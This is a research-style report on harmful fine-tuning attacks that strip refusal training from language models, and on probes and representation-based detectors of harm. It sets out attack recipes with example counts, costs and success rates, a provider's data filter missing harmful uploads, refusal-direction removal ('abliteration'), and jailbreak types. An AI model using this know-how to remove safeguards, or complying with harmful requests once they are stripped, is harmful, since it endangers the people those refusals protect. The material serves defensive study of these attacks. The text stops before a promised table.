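# What harmful fine-tuning leaves of a language model's internal sense of harm, and defences that work on representations

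## Harmful fine-tuning and how researchers read concepts inside a model

A harmful fine-tuning attack starts with a language model that its developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests. The attacker trains it a little further on harmful requests paired with answers that comply, and the model stops refusing even requests that weren't in the attacker's training data. A hundred examples are usually enough, and ten can remove most of the refusals.

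After harmful fine-tuning, a model can apparently stop refusing harmful requests while its internal states still distinguish them from harmless ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six openly available models on a hundred harmful examples each. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 92% to 96% of a set of harmful test requests before the attack and none afterwards. Yet a simple classifier, applied to the numbers that the attacked models compute while processing a request, still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones at a rate well above chance.

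### Safety training, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes probabilities for the next one. Pre-training on a huge body of text teaches it to continue text plausibly, but this alone doesn't make it helpful or cautious. Developers train it to be both afterwards, mostly through instruction tuning, which uses examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer and penalises harmful ones. The model learns to refuse harmful requests in this second phase.

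Supervised fine-tuning is the plainest way of training a finished model further. Each example consists of a system prompt $s_i$ (a standing instruction), a user's request $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. Training looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the model's weights $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta),$$

which amounts to making the target answers more probable. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer explains how to make soup or how to make explosives. A developer can use it to teach refusals and an attacker can use it to undo them.

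Updating every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, and an attacker does not need to. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights as they are and trains two small matrices beside a large one. Where the model used to multiply an input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_0$, it now computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 holds about 151 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 4 together hold 98,304. For GPT-3 as a whole, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, anyone who holds the weights can add $BA$ to $W_0$ or subtract it again.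 LoRA reduces the computing resources an attacker needs, but it also keeps the damage in $BA$, which researchers can inspect, shrink or remove.

### Open weights and fine-tuning services

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can download them and train the model on any data, with any settings, as many times as they can pay for. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) stress in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that the developer cannot recall a model that later turns out to be easy to misuse.

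With a fine-tuning service, by contrast, the provider keeps the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and gives the customer access to the resulting model. On OpenAI's service in 2023, customers could choose only the data and the number of training passes over it.

A provider that hosts fine-tuning can screen the uploaded data, mix in examples of refusal, restrict which weights may change, or test the model before serving it. It can do none of this for a model whose weights are open. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *TamperBench* that the only relevant defences for such models are those built in before release. Representation noising and perturbation-aware alignment are two such defences.

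Controlling the training run does not guarantee safety either. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) submitted a hundred explicitly harmful examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and its data filter flagged none of them. They also wrote ten examples with no harmful content that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to take on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". After this training, the model answered 87.3% of harmful test requests, up from none. These results apply to the filters used in 2023, and the researchers reported them to OpenAI before publishing.

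Researchers often use "fine-tuning attack" more broadly than this report does. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes backdoors, where the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret trigger, and poisoned LoRA adapters that attackers share for others to download. In the attack discussed here, the model stops refusing harmful requests even when the prompt contains no trigger.

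### The first attacks, judged by their outputs

Three papers from October and November 2023 showed that the attack works. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10, 50 or 100 examples, then gave each model 330 new harmful requests from 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
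|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Training on ten examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. On the Llama model, the ten-example attack updated the weights only five times. Qi and colleagues found the same effect, though weaker, without an attacker. One pass of training on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, raised the Llama model's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1%.

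Lermen and colleagues showed that harmful fine-tuning also works on a large model. Using LoRA on a single GPU, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on synthetic harmful data for under $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned model refused 5. Fine-tuning changed the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 0.62 to 0.63, so general damage to the model does not explain its compliance.

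Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, did much the same to GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market. They wrote or collected prompts that broke OpenAI's terms, had an uncensored Llama 2 model answer them, and uploaded 340 of the resulting pairs. On 59 held-out prompts, the share of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 94.9%. The test is small and a single author labelled the answers, but changing a few labels would not close so wide a gap. On 16 more difficult requests unlike the training data, the attacked GPT-4 still refused 6 until the researchers coaxed it over several turns of conversation. In hindsight, this suggests that something in the model that favoured refusal had survived.

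Harmful fine-tuning still works on newer models. Hossain and colleagues could strip the safeguards from all 21 open-weight models they tested. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B comply with most harmful requests. By contrast, Li and colleagues report that some other attacks, which edit weights directly, become less effective on newer open models.

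All three of the 2023 papers scored the models' answers. Lee and colleagues point out that refusal rates alone cannot show what changed inside a model. Fine-tuning might have erased the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it might have kept the distinction but broken the step that turns it into a refusal. These two failures look the same in the model's answers but call for different defences. Telling them apart requires access to the model's internal numbers, which Zhan and colleagues, for instance, did not have for GPT-4, so nearly everything known about the question comes from open-weight models.

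### Hidden states, directions and probes

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, represents each token at each layer with a vector called its hidden state. This vector starts as a fixed embedding of the token, and each layer adds the outputs of two components to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while a small network called an MLP works on that token's vector alone. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the vector at the last layer. Any information it can use about a request must pass through these vectors, but nobody has labelled what their numbers represent.

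One way to find out is to compare averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and recorded the hidden states at the formatting tokens that follow a user's request, where the model has processed the whole request and is about to start its answer. For a given layer and token position they then took the difference of means,

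$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf{x}(t)\ -\ \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf{x}(t),$$

where $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the hidden state for instruction $t$. Whatever the harmful instructions have in common, and the harmless ones lack, should survive the averaging, while differences of topic and wording should mostly cancel.

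Suppose hidden states had two dimensions instead of thousands, and six requests produced the invented values in the table below. The harmful requests average (3, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 1), so the difference of means is the vector (2, 1). Each request's score is the dot product of its hidden state with that vector, which is twice the first number plus the second.

| Request | Hidden state | Score | Score after a shift of (−3, −1) |
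|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 3) | 11 | 4 |
| Harmful B | (4, 1) | 9 | 2 |
| Harmful C | (1, 2) | 4 | −3 |
| Harmless D | (0, 0) | 0 | −7 |
| Harmless E | (0, 2) | 2 | −5 |
| Harmless F | (3, 1) | 7 | 0 |

A linear probe is a simple classifier that does the same thing with better-chosen weights. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and compares it with a threshold. Training picks the weights and threshold that best predict the label. With thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred requests, a probe can fit almost any labelling of its training data, so only its performance on requests it was not trained on is informative.

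The usual measure of that performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The example has nine pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. A and B score above all three harmless requests, while C scores above D and E but below F. The harmful request therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.89.

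AUROC measures only the ranking, so it can stay high when a fixed threshold stops working. With the threshold at 5.5, halfway between the two groups' average scores, the classifier gets four of the six requests right. Suppose fine-tuning moves every hidden state by (−3, −1), which lowers every score by 7, as in the last column. The order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.89. But every score is now below 5.5, so the same classifier calls all six requests harmless and gets three right, the same as chance. Lee and colleagues saw this in their attacked models, where the ranking stayed much more reliable than the old threshold.

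A probe trained on labelled examples can show that a distinction is recoverable from a model's hidden states, but not that the model uses it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) therefore defines harmfulness recognition as only what a linear probe can read, scored by AUROC, and separately measures how far a hidden state supports a refusal.

### The refusal direction

To show that a direction affects behaviour, researchers have to change the model's hidden states along it and see what the model does. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single difference-of-means vector that controlled refusal. Removing the component along that vector from every hidden state made the models answer harmful requests, and adding the vector made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds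 that this was potentially dangerous.

The word "single" now looks too strong, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of them still has much the same effect on behaviour. The intervention result still holds, and it is the main reason to think that refusal can be controlled through a fairly compact part of these models' internal representations.

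Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones and called the result a refusal direction. But when a model refuses nearly everything harmful and almost nothing harmless, the harmful requests and the refused requests are nearly the same set, so the averages alone cannot show which property the vector tracks. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, extracted the two properties at different token positions and found that they are distinct.

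## Harmfulness and refusal as two separate representations

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao and colleagues began by deleting the chat template, the formatting tokens that follow a user's request. Their models then refused far fewer harmful requests. These tokens are the same for every request and contain nothing about what the user wants, so at least some refusals seemed to form while the model processed the template, after it had read the request.

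They recorded hidden states at two positions in three open-weight chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2). The first position, $t_{\text{inst}}$, is the last token of the user's instruction. The second, $t_{\text{post-inst}}$, is the last token of the template that follows the instruction, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. The model has processed the whole request by either position, so any difference between the hidden states must come from further processing.

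### Two scores from cluster centres

Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests and of accepted harmless ones, which gave them two cluster centres at every layer and position. They then compared the hidden states of other requests with both centres by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way regardless of their length. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The score of a hidden state $h^l$ at layer $l$ is the difference

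$$s^l(h^l) = \cos\left(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{refused harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{accepted harmless}}\right),$$

where each $\mu$ is a cluster centre. It is positive when the hidden state points more towards the refused harmful requests.

Averaging over all $L$ layers gives one number per position:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h^l_{t_{\text{inst}}}, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(h^l_{t_{\text{inst}}}, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}}\right)\right]$$

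$$\Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h^l_{t_{\text{post-inst}}}, \mu^l_{\text{refuse}}\right) - \cos\left(h^l_{t_{\text{post-inst}}}, \mu^l_{\text{accept}}\right)\right]$$

The centres in the first formula come from $t_{\text{inst}}$ and those in the second from $t_{\text{post-inst}}$. Zhao and colleagues call the resulting values the model's beliefs about harmfulness and refusal. "Harmfulness score" and "refusal score" are more modest names, since each value only compares a request with two averages. Both pairs of centres come mostly from the same kinds of request, so the scores differ mainly in the token position the hidden state is taken from.

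### Requests that a model handles wrongly

The requests that help distinguish harmfulness from refusal are the harmless ones a model refuses and the harmful ones it accepts. For the harmless requests, the researchers used XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that contain alarming words. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options" to make money, although a strangle is an ordinary trading strategy. Many of the harmful requests that the models accepted came from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harm, including some in which requests often get past refusal training.

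| Request | Nearest cluster at the end of the instruction | Nearest cluster at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Hidden states at the end of the instruction ($t_{\text{inst}}$) mostly cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the template mostly cluster by whether the model refuses it. The clustering by harmfulness held across the layers of all three models. The clustering by refusal appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring token positions, but $t_{\text{inst}}$ was the only one where, in every model, harmful requests that the model accepted clustered with other harmful requests and harmless requests that it refused clustered with other harmless ones.

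With the full template, the models refuse nearly every request in the standard harmful datasets. For the $t_{\text{inst}}$ comparison, the researchers could find harmful-but-accepted requests more easily by prompting without the trailing template tokens. A model might well refuse some of these requests in normal use.

The pattern in the table also doesn't hold for every individual score. On Llama 2, refused harmless requests had clearly low harmfulness scores, while many, but not all, accepted harmful requests still had positive scores.

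Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the clustering at the end of the template. The hidden states there might still represent harmfulness, and the model might have misclassified these requests. It would then refuse the question about options because it had classified a trade as an assault. Distinguishing the two explanations requires an intervention.

### The two directions and the reply inversion task

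Each pair of centres also gives a direction:

$$v^l_{\text{harmful}} = \mu^{l,\,t_{\text{inst}}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{l,\,t_{\text{inst}}}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v^l_{\text{refuse}} = \mu^{l,\,t_{\text{post-inst}}}_{\text{refuse}} - \mu^{l,\,t_{\text{post-inst}}}_{\text{accept}}.$$

On Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, or an angle of roughly 84°. For comparison, the average cosine similarity between hidden states and the refusal direction was 0.57 for held-out refused requests and −0.14 for accepted ones. Later work such as *HARC* (2026), which tries to couple the two directions, still extracts them at these two positions.

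A low cosine similarity between two directions does not by itself show that they carry different information. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) extracted harm directions from four small instruction-tuned models in two ways, using either the largest value of each coordinate over the request's tokens or the last token of the template. The two directions were about 73° apart in the same layer, but each separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 when applied to hidden states extracted the other way. Vectors that point in very different directions can evidently hold much of the same information about harm. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also finds weak cosine similarities and calls the two representations "partially distinct", which is the most that the geometry alone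 supports.

Ordinary steering also cannot distinguish harmfulness from refusal when both directions make a model refuse, because a refusal does not show which property the researchers changed. Zhao and colleagues added each direction to the hidden states of harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of them (at layer 9), and the refusal direction up to 100% (at layer 11). The harmfulness direction was much less effective on Llama 2 and Qwen2.

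The reply inversion task is designed so that "more harmful" and "more refusing" should push the model towards opposite words. The prompt describes what a user wants, then adds the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. "Certainly" typically opens a compliant answer and "No" resembles a refusal, but here "Certainly" means that the request is harmful and "No" means that it is harmless.

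| Request and intervention | Answer without steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, direction added | No | Shifts to Certainly | Mostly stays No |
| Harmful, direction subtracted | Certainly | Shifts to No | Stays Certainly |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model describe a harmless request as harmful, even though it has to use the more agreeable word to do so. This is what one would expect if the direction tracked harm. The table's results for the refusal direction are less informative on their own, because a vector with no effect would also leave those answers unchanged.

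Subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request is a better test. If the direction represented harm, subtracting it should make the request look even more harmless, and the model should still answer "No". Instead, the model tended to answer "Certainly". The direction therefore seems to control whether the model produces refusing or agreeing words, even when those words have the opposite of their usual meaning. This is the paper's strongest evidence against the idea that the two directions are one concept read at two positions.

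The comparison was not fully controlled. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the inversion question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they applied it to every input token, including those in the template. They also had to word the question differently for different models, because some models answered the original request instead.

A reader of the LessWrong post about the paper also objected that the refusal direction had arguably failed to cause a true refusal, since "No" is an answer in this task and a true refusal would mean declining to answer at all. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name for a vector that directly produces refusal tokens, whose meaning depends on the context. They left open whether models represent the more general idea of declining to answer.

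Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the two positions without any steering, on 15 open models from four developers. They used prompts on which two models disagree, so that one refuses and the other answers. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which model A's internal score ranks the prompts that A refused above those it answered, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for model B. Their statistic is

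$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

If the score depends only on the prompt and is the same in both models, $\Pi$ is 0. A refuses exactly the prompts that B answers, so every pair that the score ranks correctly for A is ranked wrongly for B, and the two AUROCs add up to 1. If the score follows each model's own behaviour, $\Pi$ is positive. It is 0.45 to 0.49 when the score is the probability that a model opens its reply with a refusal word, which is a fairly direct readout of the model's decision.

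Scores from the end of the instruction were largely shared across models, while scores from the end of the template followed each model's own decisions. Mishra and colleagues note that their test would not detect a tendency to refuse that all the models share. Even so, the test supports the distinction between the two positions on five times as many models.

### The fine-tuning experiment

Zhao and colleagues also measured the harmfulness score after fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 harmful examples. Each example paired a harmful request with a compliant answer, which they obtained from the models themselves by steering them away from refusal along the refusal direction.

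The fine-tuned models accepted harmful requests that were not in the training data, but the harmfulness scores of those requests, measured at the end of the instruction, hardly changed. Increasing the dose of harmful fine-tuning made little difference. On this measure, the attack removed refusal but left the harmfulness representation nearly unchanged.

How much this shows depends on whether the researchers recomputed the cluster centres after fine-tuning, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional example, that the harmful centre is (1, 0) and the harmless centre is (0, 1) before the attack. A typical harmful request at (1, 0) then scores 1 − 0 = 1. If fine-tuning rotates every hidden state by 60°, this request moves to about (0.5, 0.87). Against the old centres, it scores 0.5 − 0.87 = −0.37 and looks harmless. If the researchers recompute the centres, these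 rotate with the request, and the score is 1 again.

An unchanged score would mean that a detector built before the attack still works if the score uses the original centres, but with new centres it would mean only that harmful and harmless requests remain separable somewhere in the hidden states. There are two reasons not to assume that the original centres would still work. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which studies models that write code, reports that harmful fine-tuning without a defence turned the harmfulness direction by an average of 54.4° from that of the original model. Lee and colleagues also found that frozen probes kept much of their ranking ability, but their original threshold no longer worked.

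The result also covers only the scores of harmful requests. A detector also needs harmless requests to score low, and the result doesn't show whether they still did. The attack was mild in another respect, because the training answers came from the model under attack. Learning to produce text that a model already writes when steered probably requires less change to its internal states than learning answers from a different source. Zhao and colleagues limit their robustness claim to the narrow attack they tested. They call the whole paper an existence proof whose findings may not carry over to larger models.

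In an appendix to the paper, the researchers show that a refusal direction can be computed after fine-tuning using only requests that the model accepts. They took the mean hidden state at $t_{\text{post-inst}}$ of accepted harmful requests and subtracted that of accepted harmless requests. Adding this vector to harmless requests in the middle layers made the model refuse them at a high rate. The effect weakened slightly as the number of training examples grew.

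The attacked models therefore still have a direction that can trigger refusal, and harmful and harmless requests still differ along it. But a harmful request no longer triggers refusal on its own. In the paper's main steering experiments, the researchers add a vector at every token of the instruction, which is a larger change than a difference at a single position. If they did the same here, the attack may have raised the amount of refusal signal the model needs to refuse. The experiment can't distinguish this from a weaker connection in later layers.

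Editing a model's weights to remove refusal also leaves harmfulness detectable. Llorente-Saguer examined 12 models, including "abliterated" versions, whose weights had been edited to delete the refusal direction. Harm detection in these versions matched that in the ordinary chat models to within 0.003 AUROC. Base models, which have had no chat or safety training, did almost as well. Within each model family, the best detection method differed by at most 0.013 AUROC between the base, chat and abliterated versions. This suggests that pre-training alone supplies most of what a linear classifier needs to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which would help explain why a few hundred fine-tuning examples fail to erase the distinction.

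### Latent Guard

If a model's harmfulness score persists when the model stops refusing, a developer could use the score to flag harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard. It computes the cluster centres from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and labels a new request harmful when $\Delta_{\text{harmful}}$ is positive. It needs no second model and classifies the request before the model writes the first word of its answer.

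They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. The test used requests that each model had handled wrongly. Many were jailbreaks, prompts that get a harmful request past a model's refusals by adding a string of odd text (an adversarial suffix), giving a persuasive justification or using a role-play template. Each cell below gives Llama Guard 3's accuracy, then Latent Guard's, in percent.

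| Test requests | From Llama 2 | From Llama 3 | From Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.2 / 91.0 | 97.8 / 100.0 |
| Persuasion | 0.0 / 41.6 | 6.8 / 65.0 | 17.8 / 75.0 |
| Role-play templates | 76.0 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 100.0 | 91.4 / 53.5 |
| Harmless but refused | 84.4 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 78.5 | 50.0 / 91.6 |
| Harmful but accepted | 45.5 / 93.9 | 37.3 / 59.3 | 59.4 / 54.6 |

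Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in three. Its lead was largest on persuasion against Llama 3 and Qwen2, but persuasion was also the jailbreak it missed most often on the two Llama models. These misses are consistent with the scores, because several jailbreaks lowered the refusal score while the harmfulness score often stayed high, but persuasion sometimes made the harmfulness score negative too.

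The detector did badly on less familiar data. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions recognised 34.0% and 31.7% of the unsafe inputs, against 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% but classified only 35.3% of the safe inputs correctly. On sexual content in OpenAI's moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version detected 21.5%, against 92.4% for Llama Guard 3. Adding about 50 examples from the same category to the harmful cluster raised this to 94.1%. With such additions, Latent Guard detected more unsafe texts than Llama Guard 3 in nearly every category of the dataset. But these figures cover only unsafe texts, so they do not show whether moving the centre of the harmful cluster also increased false alarms.

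One likely reason for the failures is that the model represents different kinds of harm along different directions. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for each risk category in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. They also used the reply inversion task to test whether one category's direction worked on another. Subtracting the hate and violence direction from requests in that category made the model answer "No" every time, but subtracting the political campaigning direction from the same requests did so only 32% of the time. Cluster centres built from a few kinds of harm can therefore be unreliable for detecting others. The categories lie closer together in Llama 2, and its version of Latent Guard performed much better on the moderation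 dataset before the researchers added any examples.

Mishra and colleagues reimplemented Latent Guard and tested it on harmful and harmless requests that they had reworded, reframed persuasively or wrapped in jailbreak text. In all 15 models, the original Latent Guard ranked requests by harm less accurately than TF-IDF, a method that uses only the words and word pairs in a prompt and gives rare ones more weight. Linear probes trained on hidden states at the end of the instruction did about as well as classifiers that used general-purpose sentence embeddings and nothing from inside the tested model. Much of the information in these internal scores may therefore be available from the wording of the request alone. Fine-tuning doesn't change that wording, so a stable harmfulness score is weaker evidence that the model's judgement about harm is intact than the word "belief" suggests.

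Hidden states at the end of the template were better at detecting harmful prompts. At the same false alarm rate, they caught 44% of them, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals. But this improvement tracked the models' refusal decisions, and part of it came from indirect refusals that the researchers' keyword matching had counted as answers. As Mishra and colleagues point out, such a score cannot detect a request that the model is fully willing to answer, which is the situation after a harmful fine-tuning attack. The score at the end of the instruction does not depend on refusal in the same way, but on the reworded prompts it caught fewer harmful requests than the intact models' refusals did.

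## Four meanings of persistence, and which of them the evidence supports

The claim that an attacked model "still recognises" harmful requests can mean four things. The first is that a new probe, trained on the attacked model, separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The second is that a frozen probe, trained before the attack and applied unchanged afterwards, still ranks harmful requests higher than harmless ones. The third is that the frozen probe's original threshold also still separates the two. The fourth is that the model itself uses the distinction when it judges or answers a request.

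| Claim | What it would mean in practice | Evidence after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A new probe works | With fresh labelled requests, researchers can recover the distinction | Strong in the models tested |
| The frozen probe still ranks correctly | An old detector needs only a new threshold | Mostly holds, with real losses in some models and layers |
| The old threshold still works | An old detector needs no changes | Usually fails |
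| The model uses the distinction | The model can still act on its recognition of harm | Fairly good for one reinforcement-learning attack, weak for supervised fine-tuning |

The stronger claims about probes imply the weaker ones. If the old threshold sorts nearly all requests correctly as harmful or harmless, the frozen probe must also rank them well. If the frozen probe ranks them well, a linear classifier can separate them in the attacked model, so a new probe should also be able to. No probe can show whether the model uses the distinction, and a model could even act on it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

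### New probes on attacked models

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on 300 harmful pairs each. Attack success rates on 198 harmful coding requests were 8%, 25% and 31% before fine-tuning, and 97% or 98% for all three models afterwards.

Tian and colleagues then trained a separate probe for every layer of each model, before and after the attack. The probes read the hidden state of the last prompt token for 300 harmful and 300 harmless cybersecurity requests. They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains a probe on four fifths of the requests, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every request has been tested. The results before and after the attack were nearly the same, and the AUROC stayed above 0.97 in the late layers of the attacked models.

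So the attack left plenty of information for a new classifier to find. Tian and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the original safety mechanism is unchanged, because they trained each probe from scratch. A new probe can pick up the distinction wherever it has moved. They also found that the harmfulness direction turned by 69° in Llama-3.1-8B and 72° in Llama-3.2-3B, two of the models whose new probes performed well.

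An AUROC of 0.97 is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the two sets of requests differ in wording. Studies in this area often pair AdvBench (a standard set of harmful requests) with Alpaca (a set of ordinary instructions). Lee and colleagues found that a classifier using only the words could tell these two sets apart with an AUROC of 0.992. A probe that mostly tracks wording would score about the same before and after any attack.

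Tian and colleagues also tracked individual neurons that had responded strongly to harmful requests in the original models. After the attack, 44% to 55% of them were less active, depending on the model. The paper calls this extensive suppression. But about half would have become less active if fine-tuning had raised or lowered activations at random, so the count alone is poor evidence that the attack selectively suppressed these neurons.

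### How a ranking can survive when the threshold fails

Suppose a frozen probe gives harmful requests an average score of 2 and harmless requests an average of −2. Both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. About 98% of each group then falls on the correct side. The AUROC depends only on the gap between the averages, relative to the spread:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.998,$$

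where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Suppose fine-tuning lowers every score by 3. The gap and the AUROC don't change, but only 16% of harmful requests now score above 0. The classifier gets these right, along with almost all the harmless requests, so its accuracy on equal numbers of each falls from about 0.98 to 0.58. Moving the threshold to −3 would restore the original accuracy.

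Fine-tuning can also rotate the harmfulness direction, which does affect the ranking. If the direction rotates by an angle $\theta$ and the spread stays the same in every direction, the gap that the frozen probe measures shrinks from 4 to $4\cos\theta$.

| Rotation | Remaining gap | AUROC of the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.00 | 0.998 |
| 35° | 3.28 | 0.990 |
| 54.4° | 2.33 | 0.950 |
| 72° | 1.24 | 0.809 |

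These AUROCs come from the invented example, but the angles were measured in real models. Tian and colleagues found an average rotation of 54.4° after harmful fine-tuning, and 72° for Llama-3.2-3B. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested frozen probes after ordinary further training. In four model families, a harm probe trained on the base model had a similar AUROC on its chat and reasoning successors, although the direction had rotated by up to 35°. The arithmetic in the example suggests why a rotation of that size would have little effect on AUROC. The larger rotations found after harmful fine-tuning could damage the ranking much more.

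### Frozen probes after harmful fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues tested frozen probes on six models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. They attacked each model with LoRA at doses of up to 100, using requests and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with safety labels. For the probes, they took 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests from the same dataset, so that the two groups would differ less in style than AdvBench and Alpaca do. They counted a request as harmful if the dataset's answers to it carried a severe enough safety flag, and as harmless if all its answers were safe.

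The probes read the last token at four depths, from 30% to 75% of the way through the layers. Six models, four depths and three training runs per model gave 72 measurements at a dose of 100.

The frozen probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. Their accuracy at the old threshold ranged from 0.500 to 0.950, and was 0.60 or lower in 49 of the 72 cases (guessing would give 0.50). Accuracy was generally lower where the average score had moved further (rank correlation −0.80). We would expect this pattern if much of the damage were a shift like the one in the example.

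The ranking results are somewhat inflated because the researchers trained and tested the probes on the same 400 requests, changing only the model. On Llama, the frozen probes reached an AUROC of 0.997 in one case, higher than the 0.958 to 0.973 that probes on the original model achieved on requests they hadn't seen. This is probably because the frozen probes had already been fitted to the test requests, not because the attack made harm easier to detect.

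Lee and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on Llama, with separate requests for training and testing. The frozen probe's AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, while a classifier using words alone scored 0.813. The probe's lowest score was thus only slightly above the classifier's.

### Moving the threshold

A defender who suspects such a shift can correct for it using only harmless examples. Lee and colleagues ran 100 harmless requests through the attacked model, set a new threshold that 5% of them exceeded, and tested it on 200 harmful and 100 other harmless requests. On this mixture, labelling every request harmless gives an accuracy of 0.33, and labelling every request harmful gives 0.67. With the old threshold, the accuracy was between 0.33 and 0.39 in several cases, so those probes were labelling almost every request harmless, which is dangerous in a detector because it raises no alarms.

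The next table gives the accuracy with the new threshold for three of the four models in this test, over three training runs each.

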